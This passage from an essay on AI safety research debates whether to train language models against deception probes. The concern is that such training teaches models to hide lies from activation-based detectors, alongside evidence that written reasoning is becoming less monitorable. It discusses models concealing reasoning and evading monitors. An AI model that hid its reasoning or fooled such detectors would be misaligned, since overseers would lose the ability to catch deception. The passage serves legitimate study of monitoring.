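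Another reply is that companies will adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on critics. Nanda answers that others could easily run that experiment, but accepts that critics might also have to show that the training was failing at its purpose or damaging a tool that people need.

One critic expects Goodfire to end up selling such methods to frontier developers. Nanda thinks this would be a poor business because there are only about five potential buyers, and none is likely to pay more than about $25 million for something they could rediscover themselves.

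How developers respond to the next striking result should help settle this. If a large company adopted a probe-based reward without testing a detector it had kept out of training, the critics' prediction would be right. If companies waited to run such tests before adopting the method, or dropped a profitable method because the tests failed, research would look more like a safeguard.

### Does the risk grow with capability?

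Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. That ability now appears to be declining. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that make models easy to monitor. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

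This trend supports both sides. If written reasoning reveals less, activations become more valuable as a check, and making them unreliable would do more harm. But raters who see only text will also miss more, which strengthens the case for a training signal that doesn't depend on what the model writes.

Experiments on model size don't yet favour either side. Larger models in the SOLiD follow-up told fewer undetected lies, perhaps because they started out more honest. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors worked better on more capable models that were prompted to lie, but much worse on models trained to lie. A more direct test would be to train models of several sizes against equally accurate detectors, let each move equally far from its reference model, and measure what share of lies a held-out detector catches. If that share falls as models get larger, the result would support keeping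 internal signals for monitoring, while a steady or rising share would support using them in training.

Byrnes thinks interpretability could resolve the objection for models of any size if it were so thorough that problematic thoughts had "nowhere to hide", but considers this "a long-shot".
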